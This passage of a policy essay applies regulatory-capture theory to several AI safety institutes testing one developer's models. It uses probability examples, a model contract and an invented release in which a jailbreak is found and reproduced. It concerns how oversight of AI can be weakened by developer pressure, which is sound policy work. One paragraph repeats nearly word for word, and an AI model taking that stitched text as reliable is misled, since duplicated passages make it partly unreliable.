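Laffont later explained the idea with a simpler model he developed with Mathieu Meleu. A government pays a monopoly to provide a service. If the firm's costs are low, it can pretend they are high and keep the difference as extra profit. Regulators sometimes find proof that the costs are low, and the firm will bribe them to hide it. The government must therefore offer regulators who report the proof a reward large enough to make them refuse the bribe.

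Suppose the firm's costs are low, and it would pay a bribe of up to 100 to hide this. Two sources of proof each independently reveal the truth half the time.

If one regulator has both sources, it finds proof 75 percent of the time. It could get 100 for hiding the proof, so the government has to pay it 100 each time it reports proof, or 75 on average.

Now suppose two regulators have one source each. When one finds proof, there is a 50 percent chance that the other has found it too and will report it. In that case the firm has no reason to pay for silence, so a regulator can expect only 50 on average from offering it. A reward of 50 is therefore enough to keep it honest. Each regulator finds proof half the time, so the government pays each 25 on average, or 50 in total. This is a third less than before, because the chance that one regulator will report reduces what the other can expect to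 earn by staying silent.

Separating regulators saves something only because both sometimes find proof, so it would save nothing if each could find only what the other could not. This is a problem for institutes with little time, because they find the most flaws by dividing the test areas among themselves. If only one institute tests an area, nobody else can contradict its findings there.

Each regulator must also decide whether to report before knowing what the other has found. If they can share their findings first, they can coordinate their demands for bribes, and the government's average cost goes back up to 75. Laffont says the major weakness of such arguments is the assumption that separate regulators won't collude, and warns that regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours.

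The table compares the model's main assumptions with the situation of AI safety institutes.

| Assumption | How well it fits AI testing |
|---|---|
| Regulators can hide proof but can't invent it | Partly. A partner can repeat a successful jailbreak, but whether a model gives real help with a weapon is a matter of judgement |
| The firm can reward silence | Well. The developer controls access to its next model, which can work like a bribe even if nobody mentions it |
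| The government rewards honest reports | Poorly. A damaging finding earns no set reward and may put access at risk |
| Regulators sometimes find the same thing | Only where the institutes' tests overlap |
| Each regulator decides before it knows what the other found | Poorly, if the institutes share all their results as they go |
| Regulators don't collude | Doubtful, since institutes that bargain together are in regular contact |

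The theory therefore gives only limited support for having separate AI safety institutes. They are likely to be harder to influence than a single one if some of their tests overlap, they record their findings before comparing them, and none needs the others' approval to publish.

Some evidence suggests that Laffont and Martimort's theory works in practice. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* examined a reorganisation that split the work of one American maritime agency between two. Investors treated the split as bad news for ocean carriers, as the theory would predict. But investors' reactions show only what they expected, and this is a single case from a very different industry.

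Developers are more likely to influence institutes through persuasion than bribes. In *The regulation of interdependent markets*, Fiocco and Scarpa modelled firms that lobby regulators with events and position papers, and found that separate regulators reduce lobbying but coordinate less well. Each regulator in their model oversees a different firm, so the result only weakly supports having several institutes examine the same developer.

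Separation also requires more skilled staff. For developing countries with few such people, Laffont suggests starting with fairly centralised regulation of technically demanding services and dividing it as expertise grows. A new institute could similarly rely on a partner's access at first and seek its own contract once it has staff who can use it.

### Three institutes and one bad finding

Suppose three institutes have found the same dangerous flaw in a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of softening its report enough to hide the flaw. These numbers are invented, since nobody appears to have measured how often institutes soften their findings.

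Suppose three institutes find the same flaw in a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of softening its report enough to hide it. If they publish separately and decide independently, the flaw stays hidden only if all three soften their reports, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one institute writes a single report for the group, the flaw stays hidden 20 percent of the time.

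Institutes with separate agreements still depend on the same developer, which could hint to all three that its next model will go only to testers it trusts. Suppose each institute's 20 percent chance of softening its report includes a 10 percent chance of common pressure that sways all three. In the other 90 percent of cases, each institute independently softens its report about 11 percent of the time, for a total of 20 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). All three then hide the flaw about 10 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³).

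| Who decides what to publish | Flaw hidden, no common pressure | Flaw hidden, 10% common pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One institute, for the whole group | 20% | 20% |
| All three, who must agree on a joint report | 49% | 37% |
| Two institutes, separately | 4% | 11% |
| Three institutes, separately | 0.8% | 10% |

The objection is largely right. Under common pressure, separate reports only halve the risk. A pair of institutes is almost as well protected as a large bloc, because the flaw would stay hidden 10 percent of the time even with ten.

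Once an institute has one independent partner, it would gain more by reducing the common pressure than by recruiting more partners. If the chance of common pressure fell from 10 to 5 percent, three institutes would hide the flaw about 5 percent of the time. Contracts that cover several future models would help, because the developer could not respond to a bad report by withholding the next model without breaching the contract. An outside group that tests the model only after its release would help even more, since it doesn't need the developer's permission.

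A report that every institute must agree to is the worst option in the table, because any one of the three can keep the flaw out of the report. If institutes have to publish jointly, they should at least let each member add a dissenting statement.

### A model arrangement

No government appears to have published a full plan for several institutes to seek access from one developer while staying independent. The arrangement in the table is an invented example based partly on published proposals and existing practice.

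| Term | What it requires | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Common minimum terms | Each institute signs its own contract, with at least 15 working days of testing and a helpful-only version | The European Commission's planned blueprint for common access terms; the 15 days are invented |
| Equal treatment | No institute gets a shorter window or a weaker version than another, except for classified work | An adaptation of the matching clause |
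| Separate test plans | Each institute designs its own tests, and at least two cover each major risk | Adan and colleagues proposed direct access for every participant; the overlap follows from Laffont's model |
| Separate publication | Each institute publishes its own report, and the developer can remove secrets but can't change conclusions | An extension of Laffont and Martimort's argument |
| Rules for sharing | Each institute makes a dated record of a serious finding, then shares it within one day | The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share information; recording findings first is an invented addition |
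| Joint response to exclusion | The other institutes follow agreed steps when a developer shuts one out | Invented |
| Testing after release | Each institute keeps staff and money available for tests after launch | AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 |

Some of these terms work only in combination. A developer could comply with the equal treatment clause by giving every institute only three days of access, so the clause needs a common minimum. Publishing results separately would achieve little if only one institute tested for each risk.

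The joint response has to be something the institutes would really do, which rules out a threat to stop testing. The remaining institutes would ask the developer for a written reason for the exclusion and a date when it will end, offer to run the excluded institute's most important tests, and mention the exclusion in their own reports. This would take some of their testing time and might annoy the developer, but they would not have to give up their own access.

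### An invented release

Suppose Halden, a developer based in the country of Arden, is about to launch a new model. Arden, Belmont and Corran each have an institute, and all three institutes have signed contracts with the terms above. Halden has also promised to tell them if a government asks it to withhold the model.

Each institute has 15 working days. It needs two days to set up and two to write its report, which leaves 11 for testing. A major risk takes three days to test, so each institute can cover three risks and have two days to spare.

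| Risk | Institutes that plan to test it | Without Corran |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Arden, Belmont, Corran | Arden, Belmont |
| Cyber attacks | Arden, Belmont | Arden, Belmont |
| Safeguards | Arden, Corran | Arden |
| Acting without human control | Belmont, Corran | Belmont |

On day 1, Arden's government asks Halden to keep the model from Corran until it has finished a ten-day review. Halden agrees and informs the other institutes. Belmont and Corran ask for the reason in writing. Arden's institute doesn't join them, because it is part of the government that made the request.

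Every risk still has a tester, but Arden alone now covers the safeguards. If the institutes find a flaw in the safeguards, the chance that it stays hidden rises from 11 to 20 percent, using the probabilities from the earlier example. Belmont therefore offers to run Corran's most important safeguards tests on its two spare days, 12 and 13.

On day 12, Belmont finds a jailbreak that Arden has missed, records it and sends the finding to both partners. Corran received the model on day 11 and needs two days for set-up and two for its report, which leaves only day 13 for testing. That day, it reproduces the jailbreak with its own software. Halden now has two independent results that it can't easily dismiss, and it patches the model just before launch.

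Nobody has time to test the patch before the public launch. But Corran's contract entitles it to 15 days of access, so it keeps the model for ten days after launch. It finds that a slightly different prompt still triggers the flaw, and Halden fixes the flaw properly. Belmont and Corran publish their findings and mention that Corran had the model for only five days before launch.

The arrangement worked in this case partly because Arden's government asked only for a short delay. If it had banned all foreign access, Belmont would have lost access too, and no contract could have overridden the ban. That would have left Arden's institute, which had missed the jailbreak, as the only government tester.

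Halden could also refuse to sign the contracts, or decline to renew them after two embarrassing reports. Belmont and Corran could tell the public, but they would have no legal remedy unless their countries passed a law. If they expected Halden to react that way, both might soften their reports, and separate contracts can't remove that shared pressure.

Testing after release would also be much less useful if Halden offered the model only to approved organisations in Arden, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An excluded institute might never learn how dangerous the model was.
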